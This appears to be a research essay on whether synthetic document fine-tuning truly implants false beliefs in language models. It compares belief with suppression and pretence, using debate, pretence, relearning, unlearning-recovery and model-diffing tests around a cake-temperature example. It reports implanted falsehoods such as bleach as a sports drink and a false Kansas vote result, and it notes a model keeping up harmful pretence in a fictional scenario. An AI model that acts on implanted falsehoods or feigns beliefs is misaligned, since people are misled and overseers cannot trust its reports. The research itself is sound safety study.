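The warning about false training only slightly reduced how often SDF models gave the implanted answer, while prompted models changed much more. SDF models usually failed to find the implanted falsehood in the text, except when it was among the least plausible facts. In debate, they stuck to most of the implanted facts and often argued that Claude was wrong, whereas prompted models often conceded.

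One set of transcripts concerns the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it, whereas the SDF model repeated the false result with its invented margin of 52 to 48 per cent. In the debate, Claude argued that such a narrow result was unlikely to have had immediate legal effects. The objection was weak because a narrow majority can be enough to pass an amendment, so the SDF model's resistance to it is not strong evidence of belief. The prompted model eventually apologised and called its account problematic, but it never gave the real result, so its concession under pressure does not show that it had returned to its original answer.

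In a variant of the test, the model first answered a question in line with the false fact and then had to criticise its own answer. This substantially reduced how often it kept to egregious false facts, but had less effect on plausible ones. Telling the model that another model had written the answer sometimes made the criticism more effective. The censored Qwen3 models were similarly better at recognising their own false answers when those answers appeared to come from elsewhere.

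Strong contrary evidence had a larger effect than argument. In one experiment, the SDF model appeared to find a detailed description of the true version through a web search, and its answers moved substantially towards the truth. But the original model moved just as readily towards the false version when the search returned false information, even though it had previously known the true one. A cake model that returns to 350°F after reading a page about it may therefore only be following that page. Testers should apply the same pressure to some true facts to see how easily the model abandons ordinary knowledge.

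Another experiment tested whether training had created only a reflex triggered by direct questions. The researchers surrounded each question with up to ten unrelated and provocative remarks, which can disrupt the effects of shallow fine-tuning. The SDF models gave the implanted answer no less often. This is evidence against a block that depends on a clean, direct question, but a block triggered by the topic itself could also produce this result.

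### Longer reasoning

More time to reason might reveal conflicts between an implanted fact and other information a model has learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. They used six false facts: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff.

The researchers increased the amount of reasoning in four ways. One set of prompts asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, another asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, and a third asked the model to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. In the fourth, they controlled the length directly by cutting off long reasoning and preventing short reasoning from ending. In every case, they asked the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts.

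None of the methods consistently reduced how often the model gave the implanted answer. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself after that. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most about 10 per cent of responses, usually towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

We would expect few reversals if the model had revised its belief, but there could also be other causes. The model tended to keep whichever version it adopted early in its reasoning, true or false, so its answer may have been settled before the extra reasoning could affect it. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training may not teach models to question deeply held beliefs. Few reversals are therefore weaker evidence against suppression here than they would be in a model that readily corrects itself on other subjects.

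### The inverse-cube gravity model

The tests disagreed most clearly on the gravity model of Slocum and colleagues, which used the false inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a text it was asked to criticise. If the distance between two bodies doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the real inverse square law and to an eighth under the false one. The two laws also give different answers to problems that don't mention force. The time a circular orbit takes grows as the distance to the power 1.5 under the inverse square law and as the square of the distance under the inverse cube law, so a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 8 years to complete an orbit in the first case and 16 in the second.

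The gravity model is a good candidate for an in-between state. Applying a law to problems and accepting it on reflection are both typical of believing it, and the model did only the first. Schwitzgebel's Juliet is similar in that her considered judgement conflicts with her spontaneous reactions, though in her case the considered judgement remains stable when someone raises the question.

However, the request for criticism presupposed that the text contained something false. A model asked to find an error might pick the inverse cube law because it is the most unusual statement in the text, even if the model would accept that law in other contexts. The tester could check this by asking for criticism of a text that states the inverse square law. If the gravity model rejects that law too, it is responding to the demand for an error. If it does not reject the true law, it can distinguish between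 the two laws when criticising.

That still would not rule out suppression, because asking for criticism might lift a block on the original law. To test this, we could ask the model to find mistakes in a text about chemistry and then give it the planet problem. If the request to find mistakes lifts the block, the answer should change from 16 years to 8. If it stays at 16, and the model still rejects the false law when evaluating it, an in-between state becomes more likely.

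The physics problems also need to be more indirect. They came from the open-ended test, which asks about the implanted fact, so they may have prompted the model to repeat the trained law. Answers to orbit problems that never mention gravity would be better evidence of an inference disposition. However, the orbits of real planets contradict an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues raise this difficulty, asking whether the Earth's year would become longer or some other mechanism would preserve its length. They therefore implanted false facts as part of a detailed description of a world in which those facts were true. If the description doesn't settle a consequence, the tester can't treat one answer as the one that belief requires.

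### A model told to pretend

The most serious objection to these tests is that a model can pass them by pretending to hold the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument about the four question formats that Wang and colleagues used to measure belief.

The author fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The original model almost never gave the false answer, and the fine-tuned model gave it 48 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. Placing the claim in the original model's system prompt had little effect on most measures.

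The author then added ten examples of questions answered in line with obviously false system prompts, such as one claiming that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these in the prompt, the original model scored higher than the fine-tuned one on all four measures. The examples seemed to work as an instruction to pretend, so the author replaced them with an explicit instruction to pretend. The scores rose to 100 per cent on every measure. They stayed at or near 100 per cent when the author added either of two system prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to test whether a belief was real.

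The original model had learned nothing new about honey, so high scores on these measures can't show that a model believes a claim. The post accepts that this matters less for ordinary models, which nobody has told to pretend. It matters more when researchers use the measures to develop ways of implanting beliefs, because they may select a method that produces better pretence.

Slocum and colleagues got a clearer result, since the model they instructed to pretend did poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The two findings may differ because the instructions were worded differently. In both cases, the model had conflicting instructions, one of which was to pretend, and its answer may depend on which seems more important. Worse performance under scrutiny shows that the second instruction ended this particular role. A role learned through fine-tuning might not end the same way,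 since the prompt would contain no instruction to pretend.

### When the claim conflicts with avoiding harm

The forum post proposed testing whether a model acts on a false claim when doing so conflicts with another goal. Developers train most chat models to avoid causing harm. A model that is only pretending to believe the claim might therefore stop when someone could get hurt, while a model that believes it would see no danger.

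For this test, the author fine-tuned Llama on documents that presented bleach as a good sports drink. The questions came from imaginary users who were clearly about to drink it undiluted. When the danger was less obvious, even the original model went along with the claim. The author expected the fine-tuned model to keep to the false claim and the pretending models to abandon it, but the results did not show this pattern.

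A reply to the post suggested that the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim very well. It had scored poorly on open-ended questions and on choosing between two versions, perhaps because some training documents contradicted the claim. If a model never accepted the claim, its results can't show how a model that believed it would do on this test. The reply recommended checking the documents for consistency or choosing a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only when combined with something else. It gave the deliberately silly example of a model that learns that uranium is lighter than air and then has to judge whether someone can safely jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

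Chat models have probably learned to warn people against drinking bleach whatever the context, so a model might give that warning because of its training even if it had accepted the false claim. The second suggestion would also avoid this problem, because models are unlikely to have learned a ready-made warning about uranium surfboards.

The opposite mistake is to treat a harmful answer as proof of belief. The post describes DeepSeek's R1 giving harmful answers in an invented scenario even though its reasoning acknowledged that the setting was fictional. A model can therefore keep up a pretence even when doing so conflicts with avoiding harm.

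Slocum and colleagues later used this kind of conflict with more success, putting models in situations where an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. On subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did. This is the best evidence here that SDF can produce something other than prompted pretence. But the difference appeared only for the more plausible facts, so the question remains open for the cake and gravity claims.

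### What a test of pretence needs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that beliefs implanted by SDF may still be role-play, and that how much a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it. A test should therefore include an intervention that would end role-play but leave a belief in place, and the tester needs to show that the intervention ends the pretence in models known to be pretending about a similar claim. If a cake model that is only pretending still writes 450°F into the oven code after the intervention, the same behaviour from a fine-tuned model is little evidence of belief.

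Models trained to play historical figures can help with this calibration. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a model trained to play Darwin stated something that people of his time believed, but largely withdrew it when challenged. Across the Llama and Qwen models in the study, stronger ways of inducing a persona made models defend such statements more often. The models almost never defended false statements on the same topics that people of the time would also have rejected. Models can therefore stand firm under challenge to different degrees, so a tester should compare the cake model with personas trained to different depths.

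Changing the persona is another useful check. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes telling the model that the Qwen3 assistant has a false belief, then measuring whether the belief appears more when the model plays Qwen3 than when it plays another assistant, such as Claude. If a cake model programs the oven for 450°F only when it plays its usual assistant, it is probably using a fact about that character. That explanation is less likely if the model uses 450°F under every persona, though it could have learned to pretend under all of them.

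Another proposal, made in response to the work of Wang and colleagues, trains the model to reveal any distinction it can make between implanted false facts and true ones. The tester implants 100 false facts, trains the model to tell 50 of them from true facts, and checks whether it can identify the other 50. Success would show that the model still has information that separates the two, even if this never shows in conversation. As with adversarial probes, that information might only be a trace of the synthetic documents, so the tester should also implant true facts in the same way and include them in both the training and test sets.

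## How fast the original answer comes back

Unlike most of the tests so far, a relearning test changes the fine-tuned model's weights. The tester retrains the cake model on its original answer, 350°F, and counts the training steps until the model gives that answer again. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. If this takes far fewer steps than a model would need to learn the answer for the first time, something that survived fine-tuning must have helped.

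Psychologists call this advantage savings. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) cite a modern example in *Lost but not erased*. Korean-born adults who grew up with adoptive families in Sweden or the Netherlands have no conscious memory of Korean, yet they relearn to tell its sounds apart unusually quickly.

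### Measuring savings

For a language model, savings can be defined as:

savings = 1 − (steps for the fine-tuned model ÷ steps for a model that never knew the fact)

Both models train on the same kind of examples until they reach the same level, such as a probability of 0.9 for 350°F. A value near 1 means the fine-tuned model relearns the answer almost at once, 0 means having learned it before gives no advantage, and a negative value means it is slower than the other model.

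A model that resembles the cake model but never knew the right oven temperature for a cake is hard to find. The invented dish from the earlier tests can stand in for the cake, but the two ways of using it can give opposite results. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Training | Steps until 350°F reaches 0.9 | Savings of the cake model by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cake model learns 350°F for cakes again | 30 | |
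| Original model learns 350°F for the invented dish | 24 | −0.25 |
| Original model learns 450°F for the invented dish, then 350°F | 120 | 0.75 |

The cake model has to unlearn 450°F before it can answer 350°F. A model that learns 350°F for the dish straight away has nothing to unlearn, so the cake model looks slow beside it. A fairer comparison is a model that first learned 450°F for the dish, because it also has to unlearn that answer but never learned an earlier one. Even this comparison may understate the savings from having learned the original answer, because 350°F is a common oven temperature and the comparison model might have guessed it for the dish anyway.

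Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time mainly because it lacks a reliable baseline. If an answer returns after 30 steps, the step count alone doesn't show whether the model had kept the answer or learned it from scratch. They also point out that some training methods deliberately slow later fine-tuning, which would raise the step count regardless of what the model had kept.

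### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Retraining on 350°F also gives the model the answer the tester is looking for. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger used unlearning to stop a model from stating a set of facts, none of which helps in guessing the others. They split the facts at random into two groups, retrained the model on the correct answers in one group, and tested it on the other. Any answers that returned in the second group must have come from information already in the weights.

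Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from the dates of other events. They count such a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

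Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They compared three unlearning methods. One reversed ordinary training on the chosen facts, another disrupted the model's activations, and a third trained the model on texts that stated wrong answers. The third is the closest to assertion-level fine-tuning. Their measure allows for what the retraining does to any model:

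recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

When unlearning did little damage to other abilities, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods. Most of the correct answers had therefore survived training on wrong ones. The comparison with the cake model is imperfect, because Deeb and Roger trained on every wrong option for each question, so no single false answer replaced the true one. Training on wrong answers also lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, so there was less to recover.

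The result was different for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning, which were random birth years for random names. Recovery was still high after the method that disrupted activations, but it was below 35 per cent after the other two. A rate that low could mean that almost nothing survived, because the measure doesn't subtract lucky guesses. A model with nothing stored would still have a recovery rate of at least 25 per cent by guessing among the four options. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birth years, its accuracy reached 31.2 per cent at most.

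The cake model learned its original answer in pretraining, and recovery was high for answers learned that way. A tester who teaches a model a new fact and then overwrites it may therefore underestimate how much of a pretrained fact survives being overwritten in the same way, although the evidence for this difference comes from a single dataset.

Deeb and Roger also checked the method on a model that was certain to have kept the facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birth years by training only the second half. Accuracy was 35 per cent on the suppressed birth years and 82 per cent on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed ones to 83 per cent. They warn that the method could still miss facts if each one were suppressed in a different part of the model.

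A tester could check the cake claim in a similar way because the implanted version also changed the advice about butter, vanilla and other ingredients. The tester could retrain the model on the original advice about ingredients and then ask about the oven temperature. If 350°F returned, the retraining could not have taught it directly. However, the model might have learned that the implanted baking advice was wrong and then guessed a common oven temperature. Such guesses would be less likely to succeed if the tester implanted dozens of unrelated false claims and restored the original versions of only some.

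### Sentence form and topic

Whether a stored answer returns also depends on the retraining examples, but their topic seems to matter less than first reported. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that topic mattered most. After a model had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, descriptions of the characters restored more answers than general text about wizards, and meaningless filler restored the fewest. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that these comparisons had given the larger sets of text more training steps. They gave every set the same number of steps and, because recovery rose and fell during training, recorded the best result for each. The advantage of related topics largely disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test the filler did about as well as the character descriptions.

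Yoon and colleagues then compared topic with sentence form, using a Llama 2 model that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU and then unlearned ten of them. They wanted to see whether the model would again give those authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how similar two sentences were in form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

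similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors' names averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23. Retraining on the questions about other authors' names also restored more of the missing names after all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison, it restored names within a few steps, while retraining on the questions about the same authors restored none even after many steps. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors could contain the missing name itself.

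The reversal curse may explain part of the difference. A retraining question about an author's birthplace gives the name and asks for the place, whereas the test question gives the place and date of birth and asks for the name. But the reversal curse can't explain why names returned after retraining on text that didn't include them. Yoon and colleagues found that this retraining changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the missing answers would have.

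For the cake model, questions about the standard oven temperature for other foods may therefore restore 350°F when questions about butter and vanilla don't. A tester should try both before concluding that the answer is gone. How the model learned the new claim also affects recovery. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the facts in many ways before unlearning them, later retraining restored fewer of them. Synthetic documents also express a claim in many ways, so weak recovery after synthetic document fine-tuning might reflect the variety of the training text. That variety could have removed more of the old answer or only made it harder to reach.

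### When retraining fails

A model may also fail to recover an answer because training has damaged it overall. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) distinguish forgetting that retraining can reverse from forgetting that it can't, and targeted losses from those that also affect material the model was supposed to keep. They tested this on Yi-6B, an open-weight model, using research abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, the model was 78.9 per cent accurate on the texts it was meant to forget and 65.5 per cent on those it was meant to keep. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

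| Unlearning and retraining | Texts to forget: after unlearning → after retraining | Texts to keep: after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds of gradient ascent, retrained on the forgotten texts | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| The same, but with weight changes six times larger | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Changes to selected weights only, retrained on some of the texts to keep | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
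| Stronger changes to selected weights, retrained on unrelated texts | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

Gradient ascent trains a model to make the chosen texts less probable. In the first row, it nearly destroyed the model's performance, but retraining restored that performance completely. In the second row, retraining restored almost nothing, but the model had also lost the texts it was supposed to keep, so its failure to relearn doesn't show that it had lost the chosen texts in particular. Xu and colleagues could predict the difference before retraining because the model's average activations had moved more than ten times as far in the second case. A tester should therefore check that the cake model can still learn other facts at a normal speed before interpreting slow relearning of 350°F.

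The losses in the last two rows are more targeted, and Xu and colleagues describe them as seemingly irreversible. However, they did not retrain these models on any of the forgotten texts, so the test was less likely to restore the lost performance. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore it.

The first two rows have the opposite problem, because Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the same texts they then used to test it. In some runs, accuracy rose above its original level, to as high as 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had strengthened useful features, but the extra training may instead have taught the model more about the test texts, so these rows show less clearly than the held-out design how much information survived.

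### Fast suppression and slow drift

How much survives also depends on how long fine-tuning continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar so they could tell exactly what a model had learned. The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair. It then replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and after four rounds this produces a text of 16 symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so a reader can work back from the text to the symbols behind it.

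Luo and colleagues trained small language models on this grammar, then fine-tuned them on texts that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The other three soon fell from about half of the pairs the models used to almost none. This happened first for the lowest-level rules, which produce the visible text, and last for the top-level rules, which replace the starting symbol. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

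The models could still interpret the pairs they had stopped producing. When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted pair in a text with a deleted synonym, the activations that the model used for its next prediction hardly changed. The models could also still use text full of deleted pairs to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

Prompting would not have revealed what the models had kept. When Luo and colleagues gave the models the first half of a text that contained deleted pairs, the models completed it almost entirely with permitted pairs. A prefill test could miss a stored answer in the same way, as it often did with the secret-word models.

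The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each weight change. Suppose a change in behaviour or representation requires the weights to move a distance d. If every step moves them in the same direction, they travel about ηt in t steps. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the weights travel only about η√t. The number of steps needed is therefore:

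- steady movement: t ≈ d ÷ η
- random movement: t ≈ (d ÷ η)²

Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The time taken to suppress the deleted pairs was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as in steady movement, while the time taken to lose their representation was inversely proportional to its square, as in random movement. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make suppression take ten times as long and the loss of the representation a hundred times as long. If larger models behave the same way, the original answer is most likely to survive when fine-tuning uses a low learning rate and stops soon after the model begins to give the new answer.

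Further experiments supported this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very improbable. The representation still faded at the same rate, so the continued suppression of the deleted pairs was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the fading, while weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could speed it up.

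Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a small English-French model on English alone. Its original training documents had switched between the two languages at random from sentence to sentence. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that. When they retrained it on both languages from step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When they started from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training on both languages as a model that had only ever seen English. English and Turkish gave similar results for behaviour and representation, but two larger models fine-tuned on programming style showed the pattern only in some cases.

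Luo and colleagues also measured relearning in the artificial grammar, although only in one training run. They retrained the model on all six pairs and counted the steps until it used the deleted ones at nearly the normal rate. Relearning took more steps after longer fine-tuning, and the number began to rise while the representation was still intact. Fine-tuning had kept making the deleted pairs less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo.

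While the representation was intact, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained model learned them, with the greatest advantage at the top. But it always relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly, because an untrained model needs very few steps to learn them and the fine-tuned model first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the information is gone. The cake temperature may be similar, because a model can learn a single number quickly, and the time spent undoing 450°F could hide any speed advantage. Comparing the cake model with one that first learned 450°F for the invented dish reduces this problem.

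In these experiments, fine-tuning only removed options, but the cake model learned a new answer that conflicts with the old one. Luo and colleagues came closer to this when they replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The model quickly adjusted its predictions, then took much longer to learn the new rules properly. They tracked how it adapted to the new rules, so their results don't show whether it had completely lost the old ones.

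### Savings for a forgotten language

Savings may come from something much less specific than the original answer. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate what happens to a child adopted from abroad. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as on scrambled recordings, so by that measure it could no longer recognise German speech.

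When retrained on German, a model that had learned German and then French reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8 per cent fewer than one that had learned English before French. The advantage therefore came mainly from its earlier experience of German rather than from having learned two languages.

To find which layers made relearning faster, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the model that had once learned German and the one that had learned only French, then retrained both on German after each swap. The difference in speed shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound before the model identifies a language's distinct sounds. Those layers also showed the clearest traces of German in other tests.

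The model had kept features that make German easier to learn, with no sign that it had kept words or grammar. A cake model could likewise relearn 350°F quickly because fine-tuning had left its general information about ovens and recipes intact. Savings of 14 per cent would be weak evidence that it had stored the temperature itself. The invented dish helps here too, because a model can use the same general information to learn a temperature for that dish.

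### Stored information and belief

If 350°F returns after retraining that never mentioned it, and a model that never learned the answer doesn't produce it after the same retraining, the cake model very probably still stored the original answer before retraining. As with the probe and prefill tests, this is evidence against complete erasure but doesn't distinguish suppression from pretence or an in-between state.

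Fast recovery of the original answer is also weaker evidence against belief revision than it may seem. A model that fully believed cakes should be baked at 450°F would still need to represent 350°F to understand an ordinary recipe, much as Luo and colleagues' models could interpret pairs that they no longer produced. Retraining may use that information to make the model answer 350°F again, even if the model had not been relying on it.

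Retraining also changes the model, so its later behaviour can't show which temperature it used before. The indirect tasks can help if the tester runs them before retraining. If the cake model's electricity estimates already imply 350°F and retraining quickly brings that answer back, the model had both stored and used it, as suppression requires. If the estimates consistently imply 450°F, the model may have stored the old answer without using it, which fits a changed belief or a sustained pretence better than suppression.

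## Comparing and altering the internals before and after fine-tuning

A tester who has the files of both the original model and the cake model can compare them without retraining either one. Researchers call this model diffing. It can show what fine-tuning changed and roughly which layers it changed most. The tester can then alter those parts and see whether 350°F comes back. But many of the obvious alterations supply the old answer themselves, so its return can be very weak evidence that the cake model had kept it.

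In a simplified picture, fine-tuning could make the cake model answer 450°F in two ways. It could add a late block, so that the middle layers still retrieve 350°F for a cake but something in the last layers replaces it with 450°F. Or it could rewrite the recall, so that the middle layers retrieve 450°F and the later layers pass it on. A late block would be the simplest mechanism for suppression, while belief revision would most naturally involve rewritten recall. A real model could combine them.

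### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how they appear in the output. They worked with small models and artificial tasks, which made it easier to tell what a model could do. Some models seemed to have lost an ability but began using it again after a few steps of further training.

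Lee and colleagues found something similar in 2024 after training GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Making those components easier to activate brought the toxic output back.

The cake model is a harder case because it had to learn new content, whereas a model can become less toxic without learning any. A wrapper around the cake fact would have to supply 450°F as well as block 350°F. This is easy to imagine for a direct question, but if the model also uses 450°F in oven code, safety rules and electricity estimates, the wrapper would have to intervene in all those computations. A single change to how the model recalls the temperature would be simpler. Training does not always find the simplest solution, so wider use of the new answer makes a wrapper less likely but does not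 rule one out.

### Differences in weights

The most basic comparison subtracts each matrix of weights in the original model, W₀, from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model, W₁:

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

The tester can then see how much each layer changed. A change confined to the last layers would fit a late block, and a large change in the middle layers would fit rewritten recall. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. A late change is therefore informative only if it is more concentrated than in a model trained on the invented dish, where there was no old answer to block.

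The rank of ΔW is the number of independent patterns it contains. The simplest possible change has rank 1 and consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the new matrix produces:

W₁x = W₀x + b(a·x)

The change responds to one feature of the input, measured by a·x, and adds one fixed pattern, b, to the output. This looks like a good description of a block that detects cakes and promotes "450".

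A rank-1 change can do more than that, though. Slocum and colleagues normally used LoRA adapters of rank 64. At rank 1, one pass through the 40,000 synthetic documents implanted false facts much less well, but ten passes made the method effective again. If a rank-1 change alters the temperature early enough, every later computation can use the new value. A simple weight change can therefore have wide effects, so the tester has to look at what the model computes.

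### Differences in average activations

Minder and colleagues compared activations instead. For layer ℓ and token position j, they calculated:

δ(ℓ, j) = h₁(ℓ, j) − h₀(ℓ, j)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. The researchers used 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the middle-layer differences at each of the first five tokens. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of these had learned false facts, including the cake claim, from synthetic documents.

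They interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. In a small Gemma model with the cake claim, the most probable token was "Culinary". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With this addition, the same Gemma model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with instructions for baking a cake.

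To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad subject or behaviour for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the differences did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

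These traces show what the training was about, but not whether the model accepts it. Slocum and colleagues found evidence for this distinction in models trained only on synthetic documents. When they told a model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the model sometimes named the implanted fact. It did so about as often when they told it that what it had learned was true.

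The strength of a trace can also change separately from the strength of the implanted claim. In Qwen3-1.7B, Slocum and colleagues found clear traces of six false facts on unrelated web text. Training on 8,000 synthetic documents mixed with web text weakened the traces, but the model favoured the false facts just as often. Minder and colleagues also weakened the traces by adding unrelated text, and when they added as much of it as there was synthetic text, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well.

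The tester should compare activations on the cake question before and after fine-tuning to find where the cake model changed. If fine-tuning made the late layers block the answer, the activations would be nearly the same through the middle layers and then differ greatly. If it changed what the model recalls, the large difference would appear earlier. The tester should first subtract the average difference on unrelated text, because a general bias towards baking could make the middle layers differ even if they still retrieve 350°F.

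### Shared feature dictionaries

An average difference can combine many changes. Crosscoders, introduced in 2024, are meant to separate them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that learns one dictionary of features from the joined activations of a base model and its chat version. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept and has a pair of directions, one in each model. The pair shows whether the feature belongs to both models or only one.

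For the cake model, the comparison should measure whether a 350°F feature becomes active when the model answers a question about cakes. Finding such a feature in both models isn't enough, since one would probably remain even after full belief revision. With a late block, the feature should still become active in the middle layers, perhaps alongside a new feature that promotes 450°F in later layers. If recall was rewritten instead, the 350°F feature should remain in the dictionary but stay inactive on this question.

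A feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model may not be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* explains that a crosscoder can assign a concept to the chat model alone even though the base model represents it through a combination of other features. Both descriptions score equally well under the training objective. A crosscoder trained on the cake model and its base model might therefore show an old concept, such as a very hot oven, as something that fine-tuning added.

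Standard crosscoders can also miss narrow changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and uses it to represent the differences in their activations. It found a feature relevant to the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, whereas an earlier method, DSF, succeeded in six. To count as a success, the feature had to respond to relevant text and affect the model's output when the researchers added it to the activations. The method is therefore useful for finding what fine-tuning added, but its success rate doesn't show whether the original answer is still active.

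*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose activations can't be directly subtracted. It used 100 million matched pairs of activations from general web text and chat. If the cake model's original version were unavailable, a tester could use this approach to compare the cake model with a different one. But the two would differ in many ways unrelated to the cake claim, and general text might contain too few baking temperatures for a crosscoder to learn a separate feature for them.

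### The features behind the adversarial probe

Slocum and colleagues analysed their adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary for a single model, instead of a crosscoder. They fitted a mass-mean probe, like Marks and Tegmark's, to the same facts. They then scored each feature by the dot product of its direction with the probe's, and examined the 20 features with the largest scores, positive or negative. The table gives the six they illustrated with examples. A negative score means the feature pushed the probe towards "false".

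| What the feature responds to | Score |
|---|---|
| False geographical and historical claims | −0.358 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.289 |
| "What if" scenarios that defy physics | −0.262 |
| Things that are statistically or socially normal | 0.343 |
| Classification labels, especially true and false | 0.330 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | 0.308 |

The feature for classification labels may partly reflect the probe's task, which was to classify statements as true or false. Its high score shows that a probe direction can include features of the test format as well as of the claims.

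The analysis has two other limits. The dictionary came from the standard Instruct model, so it could not contain a separate feature for anything that fine-tuning added. The scores show only which features resemble the probe direction. To find out whether the model uses the "what if" feature to treat the cake claim as hypothetical, the researchers would have to remove that feature and see whether the model's answers change.

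### Importing an answer and releasing one

Removing part of a fine-tuned model is useful only if the tester knows where the restored answer came from. LoRA is the clearest example, because training changes only the add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Switching off the add-on therefore always brings back the original model and its answer of 350°F, whether the cake model had suppressed that answer or completely revised its belief.

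We can call this importing the answer, because the answer comes from outside the model under test. Releasing an answer means bringing it back without adding any information about the fact. Only a release shows that the fine-tuned model still held the answer. Three common interventions illustrate the difference.

**Interpolating weights.** The tester mixes the original weights, θ₀, with the fine-tuned weights, θ₁:

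θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

This is the original model at α = 0 and the cake model at α = 1. The tester measures the log-odds of 450°F against 350°F at several values of α in between. The numbers here are invented.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
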